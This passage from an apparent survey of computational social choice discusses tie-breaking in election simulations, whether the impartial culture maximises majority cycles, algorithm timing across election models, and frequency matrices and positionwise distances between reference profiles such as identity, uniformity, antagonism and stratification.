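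| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | ABC |
| 2 | ACB |
| 3 | BCA |
| 1 | CAB |

The Borda scores are 9 for A, 8 for B and 7 for C. Everyone who prefers B to A already ranks B first and A last, so no coalition can elect B. But the three BCA voters also prefer C to A. If they all vote CBA, the scores become 9 for A, 5 for B and 10 for C, so C wins. The smallest successful coalition in this example elects the third-place candidate, which almost never happens according to the large-electorate theory.

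The estimates also depend on all candidates being about equally popular. Pritchard and Wilson concede that this assumption may be unconvincing for elections with many candidates, where their formulas give the smallest coalitions.

### What to report about ties

An experimenter should report how many elections were tied under each rule, how many candidates shared first place, and how the program chose among them. With 100 voters and 100 candidates, the tie-break determines the plurality winner in about half of all elections. Without knowing the tie-break, a reader cannot tell which differences between rules come from the rules themselves. Alphabetical tie-breaking can also make two rules agree more often, because it favours the same candidates under both.

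The treatment of ties also affects statistics such as the Condorcet efficiency of plurality. With three voters and three candidates, 204 of the 216 profiles have a Condorcet winner. Plurality elects that candidate outright in 168 of these profiles and produces a three-way tie in the other 36.

| Treatment of the 36 tied profiles | Condorcet efficiency |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 82.4% |
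| Draw lots among the tied candidates | 88.2% |
| Count them as successes | 100% |

All three figures are correct answers to slightly different questions. Splitting the win equally among the tied candidates gives the middle figure without the random noise of drawing lots.

In rules with several rounds, the way a tie for last place is broken can change the eventual winner. In an instant runoff with 100 IC voters and 100 candidates, about 37 candidates have no first places, and eliminating them in any order leaves the other counts unchanged. But about 37 more have exactly one first place each, and the order in which the program eliminates them can change who wins.

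Xia treats every candidate who could win under some order of elimination as a winner. This avoids choosing an order arbitrarily, but finding all the winners is computationally hard, so Xia used specialised search algorithms for the PrefLib profiles. An experimenter who uses a fixed or random order instead should say so.

Experimenters should state the exact number of voters, because 100 and 101 voters produce very different shares of Condorcet winners. An odd number prevents head-to-head ties, which is useful in experiments on cycles or Condorcet winners, but ties can still occur under plurality and Borda. For those rules, rerunning the experiment with a different neutral tie-break shows whether the conclusions depend on how ties are broken.

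## Is the impartial culture the worst case?

Some theorists accept that real voters do not choose at random but still defend the impartial culture (IC) as a worst case for majority cycles. If they are right, Guilbaud's limit of 8.77% is an upper bound for three candidates, and cycles should be rarer in real elections. Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003), in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, proved a version of this claim. Their theorem has four conditions:

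- There are three candidates.
- The number of voters grows without limit.
- All voters draw their ballots independently from the same culture.
- The culture has no majority cycle built into it. If a voter is at least as likely to prefer A to B as the reverse, and at least as likely to prefer B to C as the reverse, then the voter must also be at least as likely to prefer A to C as the reverse.

No culture that meets these conditions has a higher limiting probability of a cycle than IC. The theorem also allows ballots with ties. Voters who rank all three candidates equally have no effect on the limit, so a mixture of such voters and IC voters reaches the same maximum.

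### Why IC produces the most cycles

The proof first rules out every culture that favours one candidate over another. Suppose that voters are even slightly more likely to prefer A to B. Since the culture has no built-in cycle, they must also favour A over C, or C over B. Suppose they favour A over C. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the result reverses the expected majority for A over C. The opposite cycle reverses the expected majority for A over B. As the number of independent voters grows, the probability of either reversal tends to zero. The same reasoning works if the culture favours C over B. Cycles can therefore persist in large electorates only if all three pairs are tied in expectation, which makes the culture a culture of indifference.

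The rest of the proof compares cultures of indifference with each other. If ballots have no ties, what matters is how often each candidate is in the middle. A voter who ranks A first or last has the same preference in A's two contests, for A or against A. A voter who ranks A in the middle prefers A in one contest and the rival in the other. If a is the probability that A is in the middle, the correlation between the two preferences is therefore 1 − 2a. With b and c defined in the same way for the other candidates, the limiting probability of a cycle is

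1/4 − (1/2π) · [arcsin(1 − 2a) + arcsin(1 − 2b) + arcsin(1 − 2c)].

Every ballot ranks one candidate in the middle, so a + b + c = 1 and the three correlations add up to 1. The arcsine curve gets steeper as its argument rises from 0 to 1, so unequal correlations give a larger sum of arcsines than equal ones, and therefore fewer cycles. Tsetlin and colleagues reach the same conclusion for negative correlations, which they treat separately. Cycles are therefore most likely when a = b = c = 1/3, and IC is the only culture of indifference without ties that has these values.

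The table shows how the probability changes with the share of voters who rank B in the middle, if A and C split the remaining middle places equally.

| Voters with B in the middle | Limiting probability of a cycle |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 1/3 (IC) | 8.8% |
| 1/2 | 8.3% |
| 2/3 | 7.2% |
| 9/10 | 4.1% |
| All | 0% |

In the last row, half the voters cast ABC and half cast CBA, which shows that tied pairs alone do not cause cycles. The curve is flat near IC, so moderate departures within cultures of indifference make little difference.

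Ballots with ties also make cycles less common. In 1995, Bradford Jones and colleagues drew ballots uniformly from the 13 weak orders of three candidates and found cycles in 5.6% of simulated elections with 1,000,001 voters. In this model the correlations rise from 1/3 to 2/5, which gives a limit of 5.35%, so the simulated figure is probably a little high by chance.

Jones and colleagues thought that more realistic ballots would help explain why cycles are so rare in practice. Tsetlin and colleagues reply that any departure from the impartial culture makes a cycle less likely in large electorates, unless the departure itself builds in a cycle. A lower rate of cycles is therefore not evidence that a new model is more realistic.

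### Relaxing the conditions

The theorem does not hold for a fixed number of voters. Tsetlin and colleagues give a counterexample in which voters cast ABC with probability 1/2 + 2ε, and CAB and BCA with probability 1/4 − ε each, for a small positive ε. If ε = 0.001, the probabilities are 50.2%, 24.9% and 24.9%. On average, about three voters in four prefer A to B, about three in four prefer B to C, and 50.2% prefer A to C, so the expected majorities do not form a cycle. But C can easily beat A by chance, and in a fairly large electorate this almost always completes a cycle.

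| Voters | Probability of a cycle when ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 101 | 48% |
| 10,001 | 34% |
| 1,000,001 | 0.003% |

With 101 voters, cycles are more than five times as common as under IC. A small enough ε brings the probability of a cycle close to 1/2 for a given number of voters, but for any fixed ε the probability is close to 0 when the electorate is large enough. Tsetlin and colleagues state the first result for any electorate, but it fails for very small ones. Three voters produce a cycle only if each of the three ballots occurs once, which has a probability of at most 6 × 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 18.75%.

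Without the condition on built-in cycles, IC is far from the worst case. If each voter casts ABC, BCA or CAB with probability 1/3, the probability of a cycle tends to 1 as the number of voters grows. For m candidates, the corresponding culture gives equal probability to the m rotations of a fixed list, as in Zwicker's example with ten voters. Sauermann proved that, for every odd number of voters, this cyclic culture has the lowest probability of a Condorcet winner of any culture with independent voters.

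The minimum is easy to calculate. In the cyclic culture, a Condorcet winner must be the first choice of more than half of the voters, since every voter who doesn't rank a candidate first ranks it below the one just before it in the list. A candidate with a majority of first choices is a Condorcet winner under any culture, but other cultures also allow Condorcet winners with fewer first choices. The table compares the cyclic culture with IC.

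| Candidates | Voters | Condorcet winner under IC | Condorcet winner under the cyclic culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 94.4% | 77.8% |
| 3 | 99 | about 91% | under 0.1% |
| 8 | 3 | 72.9% | 34.4% |
| 8 | 7 | 64.1% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3 | about 26% | 3.0% |

Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari had already argued in 2005 that the cyclic culture minimizes the probability of a Condorcet winner. But Gehrlein had claimed that IC gives a lower bound on this probability, reasoning that cycles should be most likely when preferences are closest to balanced between every pair of candidates. Sauermann's theorem refutes this claim. Though the cyclic culture treats all candidates alike, preferences between pairs of them are far from balanced, with 90% majorities in Zwicker's example.

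Tsetlin and colleagues regard a built-in cycle as a degenerate case, because large samples reproduce the cycle that the modeller assumed. This is a fair reason to exclude it from the theorem. But someone who cites IC as a worst case for real elections has to assume that the electorate has no underlying cycle, which is much of what the argument is meant to establish. Survey evidence supports that assumption for national elections, but it is weak evidence about a committee choosing among a few similar proposals.

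The theorem also requires voters to be independent. The impartial anonymous culture (IAC) produces cycles in 1/16 of large three-candidate elections, and Tsetlin and colleagues cite this lower figure in support of their thesis, but the theorem does not explain it. The ranking shares drawn at random for an IAC election almost never make all the pairs exactly tied. In a large IAC election, cycles occur when the drawn shares are cyclic, which has probability 1/16.

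The *maximal culture*, another model with dependent ballots, produces more cycles than IC. It draws the number of voters with each ranking independently and uniformly between zero and a fixed maximum. Gehrlein and Dominique Lepelley showed in 1997 that its probability of a cycle is at least 11/120, or 9.2%. Tsetlin and colleagues mention this figure but set it aside because the total number of voters varies from one election to the next. The excess over IC is small, but it shows that a model can produce more cycles than IC without favouring any candidate or having a cycle deliberately built in.

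### More than three candidates

Tsetlin and colleagues conjecture that the theorem holds for any number of candidates, but they doubt that a rigorous proof is tractable. In support, they note that with four candidates, 24 of the 64 possible sets of majority results are consistent rankings and 40 contain a cycle. All 40 can persist in large electorates only if every pair is tied in expectation. It also seems plausible that the culture with the most cycles overall has the most cycles within each group of three candidates and treats all candidates alike. IC has all these properties, but other cultures might too, because the distribution of ballots within each group of three doesn't determine the distribution of complete rankings.

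Under the three-candidate theorem's other conditions, IC also minimises the limiting probability of a Condorcet winner for four candidates. This follows from the counting argument used earlier to show that the probability of having no Condorcet winner doubles from three candidates to four. In the limit, the margins under a culture of indifference follow a normal distribution that is symmetric around zero. If ballots have no ties, the probability of having no Condorcet winner is then half the sum of the cycle probabilities of the four groups of three candidates. By the three-candidate theorem, each of these is at most 8.77%, so half their sum is at most 17.5%, which is the IC value. If some pair is not tied in expectation, at most one group of three can cycle in the limit, and the probability is at most 8.77%. This does not prove the conjecture about cycles, because cycles can also occur among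 the candidates below a Condorcet winner.

Sauermann still described the general claim as a conjecture in 2022. Xia (2020), in *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice*, gives what he calls an asymptotic answer, that IC maximises the probability of cycles, up to a constant factor, among all cultures with independent, identically distributed ballots. This holds because the probability under IC stays above a positive constant as the electorate grows, and no probability can exceed 1. The result is consistent with the cyclic culture, where the probability tends to 1, compared with 0.0877 under IC. The exact conjecture therefore appears to be open.

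### A slight common preference

Although IC is a maximum, it can be a poor approximation to nearby cultures. In the *perturbed culture*, which Oliver Williamson and Thomas Sargent introduced in 1967, each voter casts one particular ranking with probability θ and otherwise draws a ranking uniformly. IC is the case θ = 0. According to *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (2026), for any θ above zero, however small, the probability of Condorcet's paradox tends to 0 as the electorate grows.

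Suppose θ is 5% and the common ranking is ABC. The uniform voters cancel out in expectation, so the expected margins of A over B, B over C and A over C are each 5% of the electorate. The standard deviation of each margin is about √n.

| Voters | Expected margin | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 10 |
| 400 | 20 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 100 |

With about 100 voters, the common preference is half the size of the random variation, and the probability of a cycle is still above 8% if the number of voters is odd. With 10,000 voters, a cycle would require C to beat A when C is expected to lose by five standard deviations, which happens less than once in three million elections. The common preference and the random variation are equal in size at about 1/θ² voters, which is 400 for θ = 5% and 10,000 for θ = 1%. IC can therefore be a reasonable approximation for a divided committee but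 a very poor one for a city where opinion is divided in nearly the same way.

Tsetlin and colleagues give a similar calculation for any number of candidates. If the expected margin for every pair is at least 10% of the electorate, 951 voters are enough to keep the probability of reversing any one majority to about 0.1%. With three candidates there are three majorities, so the election is free of cycles with probability at least 99.7%.

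The Mallows model behaves in the same way. For every dispersion parameter φ below 1, the candidate at the top of the central ranking becomes the Condorcet winner with probability tending to 1, so Caizergues and colleagues describe the limit as trivial.

List (2001) proved in *Some Remarks on the Probability of Cycles* that a slight deviation from IC can send the probability of a cycle to either 0 or 1. His results use a test by Nicholas Miller, which is based on three differences in ballot counts, ABC minus CBA, BCA minus ACB, and CAB minus BAC. There is a cycle exactly when the three differences have the same sign and none is as large as the other two combined.

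We can also apply the test to the culture's probabilities instead of ballot counts to see what happens in large electorates. If we raise the probability of ABC from 1/6 to 1/6 + ε and lower that of CAB to 1/6 − ε, the first difference is positive and the last is negative, so the probability of a cycle tends to 0 as the electorate grows. If we raise ABC, BCA and CAB by ε each and lower the other three rankings by ε each, all three differences are equal and positive, and the probability tends to 1. List concludes that IC is "a rather unstable limiting case".

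List treats which kind of deviation is more common as an empirical question, but considers the first kind more plausible because its conditions are less demanding and real cycles are rare. We can also calculate how often each kind would occur by chance. In a large IC election, random variation moves the shares of the six rankings slightly away from 1/6, with every direction equally likely, and this produces a cycle 8.77% of the time. So if we change the six probabilities by a tiny amount in a random direction, the new culture has a built-in cycle with probability 8.77%, which makes cycles nearly certain in large electorates. The other 91% or so of small random changes make cycles vanish in large electorates.

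List's result assumes that all voters follow the same culture. Xia drops this assumption and uses the model from his work on ties, in which an adversary chooses each voter's distribution from a permitted set, under the same conditions. The method comes from *smoothed analysis*, in which an adversary sets up an unfavourable situation and random noise then disturbs it. Computer scientists developed smoothed analysis to study algorithms that are slow on a few contrived inputs but fast in practice.

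Xia proves that if no mixture of the permitted distributions contains a cycle, even one made up partly or wholly of ties, the probability of a majority cycle falls exponentially with the number of voters, whatever the adversary does. Otherwise, the adversary can keep the probability above a fixed positive level for infinitely many electorate sizes.

IC is a case of the second kind because all its pairs are tied. So is any model in which the adversary can rename the candidates freely, since the average of a distribution over all renamings is uniform. For example, if voters form six equal groups, each leaning towards a different one of the six rankings of three candidates, the groups cancel each other out and cycles remain possible in large electorates, even though every voter has a real preference. Cycles disappear in List's first example because the voters lean the same way.

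### Quantities other than cycles

Whether IC is exceptional or typical can depend on which property of elections is studied. In *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, Durand (2025) used the perturbed culture to study how often a coalition of voters can manipulate the result. For each of three voting rules, he found a critical value of θ below which almost every large election is open to manipulation and above which almost none is.

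For instant runoff voting the critical value is 0 for any number of candidates, so the slightest common preference is enough to protect large elections from manipulation. IC lies exactly at the threshold, where Durand conjectures that the share of manipulable elections tends to a limit strictly between 0 and 1. Testing instant runoff only under IC would therefore overstate its vulnerability.

For plurality with runoff, in which the two candidates with the most first places go on to a second round, the critical value is (m − 3)/(5m − 3) for m candidates, or 5.9% for four candidates and 14.9% for ten. If 5% of the voters share a ranking and the rest vote at random, a large runoff election with four candidates is almost always manipulable, even though majority cycles almost never occur. The result under IC therefore also holds for a range of nearby cultures.

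The time that an algorithm needs is a common subject of experiments on IC ballots. Szufa and colleagues timed a standard optimisation program on 480 elections with 100 candidates and 100 voters, drawn from 18 models. There were 20 elections from each model, except for 80 each from the urn and Mallows models. The program computed the winners under two rules:

- *Harmonic Borda* elects a committee, in this case by minimising the voters' total dissatisfaction. A voter's dissatisfaction is the number of candidates ranked above the best-placed committee member, plus half the number ranked above the next member, a third of the number for the one after that, and so on.
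- The *Dodgson* rule elects the candidate who needs the fewest exchanges of neighbouring candidates on the ballots to become the Condorcet winner.

These are the average times in seconds for some of the models:

| Model | Harmonic Borda | Dodgson |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial culture | 155.7 | 251.4 |
| 4-Sphere | 1,614.1 | 232.3 |
| Sphere | 126.8 | 230.5 |
| Caterpillar group-separable | 44.7 | 513.0 |
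| Mallows | 17.3 | 264.2 |
| Urn | 11.1 | 30.0 |
| Single-peaked (Walsh) | 3.6 | 281.1 |

For Harmonic Borda, the 4-Sphere model, which places voters and candidates at random on a higher-dimensional sphere, took ten times as long as IC on average. IC looks like a worst case when compared only with the popular Mallows, urn and single-peaked models. Fourteen of the 18 models averaged less than 25 seconds.

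This average depends heavily on a few elections. The standard deviation was 3,912 seconds, and the slowest election took about five hours, more than half of the total time for the 4-Sphere model. The other 19 still averaged about 750 seconds, and the ten slowest elections in the whole dataset all came from this model. The 4-Sphere model is therefore harder than IC for this program, although 20 elections are too few to say by how much.

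IC is typical for the Dodgson rule. Most models averaged between 210 and 290 seconds, and five were slower than IC. The slowest was the caterpillar group-separable model, in which a coin toss puts the first candidate on a fixed list at the top or bottom of the ballot, another puts the second at the top or bottom of the remaining places, and so on.

Every pair of candidates is tied in expectation under this model, as under IC. But every group-separable election with an odd number of voters has a Condorcet winner and no majority cycles, even though this model was the hardest for the Dodgson rule. With three candidates, the first candidate in the list is never ranked in the middle, which corresponds to the 0% in the first row of the table of cycle probabilities. Szufa and colleagues doubt that such ballots would occur in practice, but include them because they can expose unexpected weaknesses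 in an algorithm.

The same experiment recorded the winner's Copeland score, counting one point for each head-to-head win and half a point for each tie. The maximum is 99, and the winner scored at least 90 in 449 of the 480 elections. The lowest score came from a different type of group-separable election, the balanced type, in which each split divides the candidates into two groups of roughly equal size. Group-separable elections with an even number of voters always have a candidate who loses no head-to-head contest, so this low score must come from many ties. With 101 voters, the score could not have been this low. However, most of the other low scores came from models that place voters and candidates on a circle or a sphere, where there isn't always a candidate who loses no contest.

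IC can also make an algorithm look better than it is. The *Chamberlin–Courant* rule chooses a committee by considering only each voter's favourite member. An exact solution is hard to compute, so experimenters often use a fast method that adds one candidate at a time. The resulting committees had an average dissatisfaction score 14% above the optimum on IC elections and 138% above it on urn elections. Urn ballots contain many copies of the same rankings, so the best committee leaves few voters dissatisfied, and even a small mistake can be a large percentage of the optimum. A method that starts with all candidates and removes them one at a time did about equally well on both models, with averages 17% and 19% above the optimum.

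## Identity, uniformity, antagonism and stratification compared

The impartial culture (IC) produces a particular kind of disagreement among voters, which is easier to recognise next to a few fixed profiles. Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues (2021), in *Putting a Compass on the Map of Elections*, chose four profiles as reference points:

- *Identity*: all voters cast the same ranking.
- *Uniformity*: every possible ranking occurs equally often.
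- *Antagonism*: half of the voters cast one ranking and the other half cast its reverse.
- *Stratification*: all voters agree on which half of the candidates is better, and every ranking that respects this division occurs equally often.

With four candidates, every identity ballot might be ABCD, and the antagonism ballots might be ABCD and DCBA. If every voter ranks A and B above C and D, the stratification ballots are ABCD, ABDC, BACD and BADC. Uniformity contains all 24 rankings.

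Identity works with any number of voters, and antagonism needs an even number. For an even number m of candidates, stratification needs a multiple of ((m/2)!)² voters and uniformity a multiple of m!. These numbers are 4 and 24 with four candidates, but about 9 × 10^128 and 9 × 10^157 with 100, so experiments with 100 candidates can only approximate stratification and uniformity.

### Frequency matrices

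A *frequency matrix* gives the share of voters who place each candidate at each position. The table shows the matrices for the four profiles with four candidates. Each cell lists the shares of voters who place the candidate first, second, third and fourth.

| Candidate | Identity | Uniformity | Antagonism | Stratification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 0, 0, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 |
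| B | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0, 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 |
| C | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0, 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2 |
| D | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 0, 0, 1/2 | 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2 |

Each candidate's shares add up to 1, because every voter ranks every candidate. The shares at each position also add up to 1, because every voter puts exactly one candidate there.

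### Uniformity and the impartial culture

Uniformity is a single profile, apart from the order of the voters, whereas IC is a probability distribution over profiles. Profiles sampled from IC rarely match uniformity exactly. With four candidates and 24 voters, the probability of a match is about one in two billion.

A probability distribution over ballots can also have a frequency matrix, in which each entry is the probability that a random ballot places a given candidate at a given position. *Expected Frequency Matrices of Elections* (Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues, 2022) calculates these matrices for several cultures. Under IC, every entry is 1/m, so the expected matrix is the uniformity matrix, and the matrices of IC samples approach it as the number of voters grows.

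Head-to-head results under IC, however, do not approach those under uniformity. In uniformity, every contest is an exact tie, so there is no Condorcet winner. In large IC elections with an odd number of voters, random departures from uniformity, of order √n votes, decide every contest, and with four candidates a Condorcet winner exists 82.5% of the time.

### Winners and ties with four candidates

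| | Identity | Uniformity | Antagonism | Stratification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Borda points of A, B, C, D | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1.5 each | 1.5 each | 2.5, 2.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Condorcet winner | A | None | None | None |
| Plurality winners | A | All four | A and D | A and B |
| Borda and Copeland winners | A | All four | All four | A and B |
| Antiplurality winners | A, B and C | All four | B and C | A and B |

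In uniformity, every anonymous and neutral rule produces a four-way tie because any renaming of the candidates leaves the same 24 ballots. Symmetry also forces a tie in Condorcet's three-ballot cycle.

Antagonism has less symmetry. Swapping the names of A and D, and of B and C, makes the two camps trade ballots and leaves the profile otherwise unchanged. An anonymous and neutral rule must therefore elect A and D together, B and C together, or all four. Plurality elects A and D because they have all the first places. Antiplurality elects B and C because they have no last places. Copeland elects all four because every head-to-head contest is a tie.

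If the number of voters is odd, the two camps cannot be equal. Suppose 51 voters cast ABCD and 50 cast DCBA. A then beats every other candidate by 51 to 50, and the Borda totals are 153 for A, 152 for B, 151 for C and 150 for D. If one voter moves from the larger camp to the smaller, D beats everyone and the Borda order reverses. One vote therefore decides the winner under plurality, Borda and Copeland, while antiplurality still has a tie between B and C.

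In stratification, every voter prefers A and B to C and D. A rule that meets the Pareto condition never elects a candidate if every voter prefers the same rival, so it cannot elect C or D. An anonymous and neutral rule must tie A and B, and with more candidates it ties the whole top half.

Under identity, A is the obvious winner because every voter ranks it first. Antiplurality gives a three-way tie because it counts only last places, and D has all of them.

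### Profiles with the same matrix

Several profiles can have the same frequency matrix. Here are two profiles with four voters each:

| Voter | First profile | Second profile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABCD | ABCD |
| 2 | BCDA | BADC |
| 3 | CDAB | CDAB |
| 4 | DABC | DCBA |

In both profiles, each candidate is in each position once, so both have the uniformity matrix. In the first, A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, all by three votes to one. In the second, all six contests are ties, as they are under uniformity. *Understanding Distance Measures Among Elections* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2022) gives a three-candidate example, where the six different rankings have the same matrix as two copies of Condorcet's cyclic ballots.

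They also measured how much information a matrix loses. With four candidates and five voters, there are 4,095 different elections if the names of candidates and voters are ignored. These have 1,746 different frequency matrices, but only 513 different sets of head-to-head results and 131 different sets of Borda scores.

Even so, the matrix sometimes determines whether a Condorcet winner exists. On each ballot, a candidate gets one Borda point for every rival it is ranked above, so its Borda total equals its combined votes in all its head-to-head contests. With four candidates, a Condorcet winner needs more than half the votes in each of three contests, so it must average more than 1.5 points per ballot. In uniformity and antagonism, every candidate averages exactly 1.5. In stratification, A and B each average 2.5 points, but 2 of those come from beating C and D on every ballot, so A and B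 tie with each other. No profile with any of these three matrices therefore has a Condorcet winner.

Most position matrices are less conclusive about the Condorcet winner. *Properties of Position Matrices and Their Elections* (2023) examined 480 elections with eight candidates and 80 voters each. In 94 of them there was no Condorcet winner, but for 92 of those, another election with the same matrix has one. On average, each matrix allowed 2.6 candidates to be the Condorcet winner.

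### Telling diversity from conflict

Uniformity and antagonism have identical head-to-head results and Borda scores, although uniformity represents a full range of opinions and antagonism two opposing camps. Many measures of agreement therefore treat them as equal. *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections* (Faliszewski, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2023) discusses the *agreement index*, which is the average margin over all pairs of candidates, as a share of the electorate. It is 1 for identity and 0 for both uniformity and antagonism. For stratification it is 2/3 with four candidates, because four of the six contests are unanimous, and it approaches 1/2 as candidates are added. An IC election with 100 voters has an agreement index of about 0.08.

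Some earlier writers used 1 minus this index as a measure of diversity or polarization. Faliszewski and colleagues object that it only measures disagreement. To measure polarization, they find the single ranking with the smallest total swap distance to all the ballots. Then they find the pair of rankings with the smallest total, counting each ballot's distance to the nearer of the two. The *polarization index* is the drop in total distance from the single ranking to the pair, as a fraction of the largest total that a single ranking can have.

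In antagonism, two rankings match all the ballots exactly, which reduces the total distance to 0, so the index is 1. In identity, one ranking matches all the ballots, so the index is 0. For uniformity with three candidates, the best single ranking has a total distance of 9 from the six ballots. The total falls to 4 when each ballot is measured from the nearer of ABC and CBA, so the index is (9 − 4)/9, or about 0.56.

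Uniformity looks fairly polarized here because two rankings represent the six possible ballots quite well. The index falls to 0.232 with eight candidates, 0.054 with 100 and 0.024 with 500. The index is therefore a poor way to separate a diverse electorate from a polarized one when there are only three or four candidates.

### Drawing the profiles at random

Antagonism and stratification also have random versions, in which the voters choose independently from the permitted ballots, with equal probabilities.

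In random antagonism, each voter tosses a coin to choose between ABCD and DCBA. Every pair of candidates is tied in expectation, as under IC, but a majority cycle is impossible because the ranking chosen by more voters decides every pairwise contest. With an odd number of voters, there is a Condorcet winner, which is A or D with probability 1/2 each. B and C can never be the Condorcet winner, whereas under IC all four candidates have the same chance. With an even number of voters, equally many may choose each ranking, in which case all six contests tie.

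In random stratification, each voter shuffles the better half of the candidates and then, separately, the worse half. The better candidates beat all the others unanimously, so the Condorcet winner is the candidate who beats every rival within the better half. Each voter's ranking of that half is uniformly random. A Condorcet winner therefore exists exactly as often as under IC with half as many candidates. These are the probabilities for large odd electorates:

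| Candidates | Impartial culture | Random stratification | Random antagonism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 82.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 68.5% | 91.2% | 100% |
| 8 | 58.5% | 82.5% | 100% |
| 10 | 51.1% | 74.9% | 100% |

Random stratification can still produce majority cycles among the worse candidates. With six candidates, each half independently has a cycle with probability 8.8%, so at least one cycle occurs with probability 16.8%.

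### The positionwise distance

To say how far IC is from any of these profiles, we need a measure of distance between elections. The *positionwise distance* of Szufa and colleagues compares the frequency matrices of two elections with the same number of candidates. The elections can have different numbers of voters because the matrices contain shares of voters.

The first step is to compare two candidates, one from each election. Each has a list of shares, one for every position. The *earth mover's distance* between two such lists is the least work needed to turn one into the other by moving shares between positions, where moving a share δ from position i to position j takes δ × |i − j| work. For example, turning identity's list for A (1, 0, 0, 0) into antagonism's list (1/2, 0, 0, 1/2) means moving a share of 1/2 over three positions, so the distance is 1.5.

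Running totals give the same result without a search for the cheapest moves. We add up each list from the first position onwards, subtract one set of totals from the other, and sum the absolute differences. For A in identity and any candidate in uniformity, the calculation is this:

| Up to position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, candidate A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uniformity | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
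| Difference | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

The differences for A add up to 1.5. For B, the running totals are 0, 1, 1, 1, and the differences of 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 and 0 add up to 1. By symmetry, C also contributes 1 and D contributes 1.5. The distance between identity and uniformity with four candidates is therefore 1.5 + 1 + 1 + 1.5 = 5.

The second step is to match the candidates of the two elections one to one so that the sum of their distances is as small as possible. In the calculation above, every matching gives 5 because all the candidates in uniformity have the same list. In other cases the matching matters. If all voters cast ABCD in one election and DCBA in the other, matching A with D, B with C, C with B and D with A gives a distance of 0, because the elections differ only in the candidates' names. There are m! possible matchings, but standard algorithms find the best one quickly.

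The earth mover's distance accounts for how far a candidate moves in the ranking. Adding up the differences between the shares would be easier, but it would treat a move from first to second place like a move from first to last. With 100 candidates, that sum is 198 between identity and uniformity and 196 between identity and stratification, so partial agreement would look almost as far from unanimity as no agreement. The earth mover's distance puts stratification about half as far from identity as uniformity is.

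### Distances between the four profiles

Boehmer and colleagues (2021) derive formulas for all six distances when m is divisible by 4. The table also gives each distance as a share of the distance between identity and uniformity, in the limit of many candidates.

| Pair | Formula | m = 4 | Share in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and uniformity | (m² − 1)/3 | 5 | 1 |
| Identity and antagonism | m²/4 | 4 | 3/4 |
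| Uniformity and stratification | m²/4 | 4 | 3/4 |
| Antagonism and stratification | 13m²/48 − 1/3 | 4 | 13/16 |
| Identity and stratification | (2/3)(m²/4 − 1) | 2 | 1/2 |
| Uniformity and antagonism | (2/3)(m²/4 − 1) | 2 | 1/2 |

The shares converge quickly as the number of candidates grows. With 12 candidates, they are already 0.755 for the two pairs whose limit is 3/4, 0.811 for antagonism and stratification, and 0.490 for the last two pairs.

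No two elections are farther apart than identity and uniformity. The 2021 paper confirmed this by computer for three to seven candidates, and the 2022 paper by Boehmer and colleagues proved it in general. The proof again uses running totals. For two totals a and b between 0 and 1, the difference |a − b| equals a + b − 2 · min(a, b), and min(a, b) is at least a · b. The running totals of all the candidates at position j add up to j, because j candidates fill the first j places on every ballot.

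Now consider the m matchings that we get by shifting one election's list of candidates one place at a time. Across them, each candidate of one election meets each candidate of the other exactly once. The sum of the products a · b therefore averages (1² + 2² + … + m²)/m = (m + 1)(2m + 1)/6, so the average distance is at most

m(m + 1) − (m + 1)(2m + 1)/3 = (m² − 1)/3.

The best matching is at least as good as the average, so the positionwise distance cannot exceed this value.

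Choosing antagonism and stratification as the other two reference profiles involved some judgement. Boehmer and colleagues looked for a 6 × 6 matrix as far as possible from both identity and uniformity. The largest possible sum of the two distances was 14.66, but the matrix that reached it had no obvious meaning, so they chose antagonism, with a sum of 14.33. Stratification then turned out to have the largest possible sum of distances to the other three. Antagonism's distance to the nearer of identity and uniformity is 5.33, while the largest possible is 7.18. Szufa and colleagues found sets of four matrices that are farther apart for four or five candidates, but saw no way to extend them to larger elections.

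A more precise measure compares the ballots directly, matching both the candidates and the voters of two elections to make the total swap distance as small as possible. This is computationally hard. Szufa and colleagues report that comparing several hundred elections with ten candidates and 50 voters took several weeks on a powerful computing cluster. For the reference profiles with four candidates, we can count the swaps by hand. Identity is 3 swaps per voter from both uniformity and antagonism, but 1 from stratification. Uniformity and antagonism are 1.83 swaps apart.

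The swap distance between uniformity and antagonism is 0.61 of the maximum, while the positionwise distance is 0.4 of the maximum. With many candidates, the swap distance between these two profiles seems to approach the maximum, while the positionwise distance stays at about half. The positionwise distance therefore makes a polarized electorate look more like a diverse one than it is.

### Mixing two profiles

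Averaging two frequency matrices with weights α and 1 − α gives the matrix of a mixed electorate. With equal weights on identity and uniformity and four candidates, A's list of shares is 5/8, 1/8, 1/8, 1/8. This mixture is halfway between the two profiles, at distance 2.5 from each. Varying α gives a path of matrices from one profile to the other.

The mixture lies between the two profiles only if the candidates are in their best matching before we average. Suppose all voters cast ABCD in one election and DCBA in the other. These elections are at distance 0, but an equal mixture of them is antagonism, which is at distance 4 from both. Any two of the four reference matrices are already in a best matching as written above, so the mixtures on all six paths lie between their endpoints.

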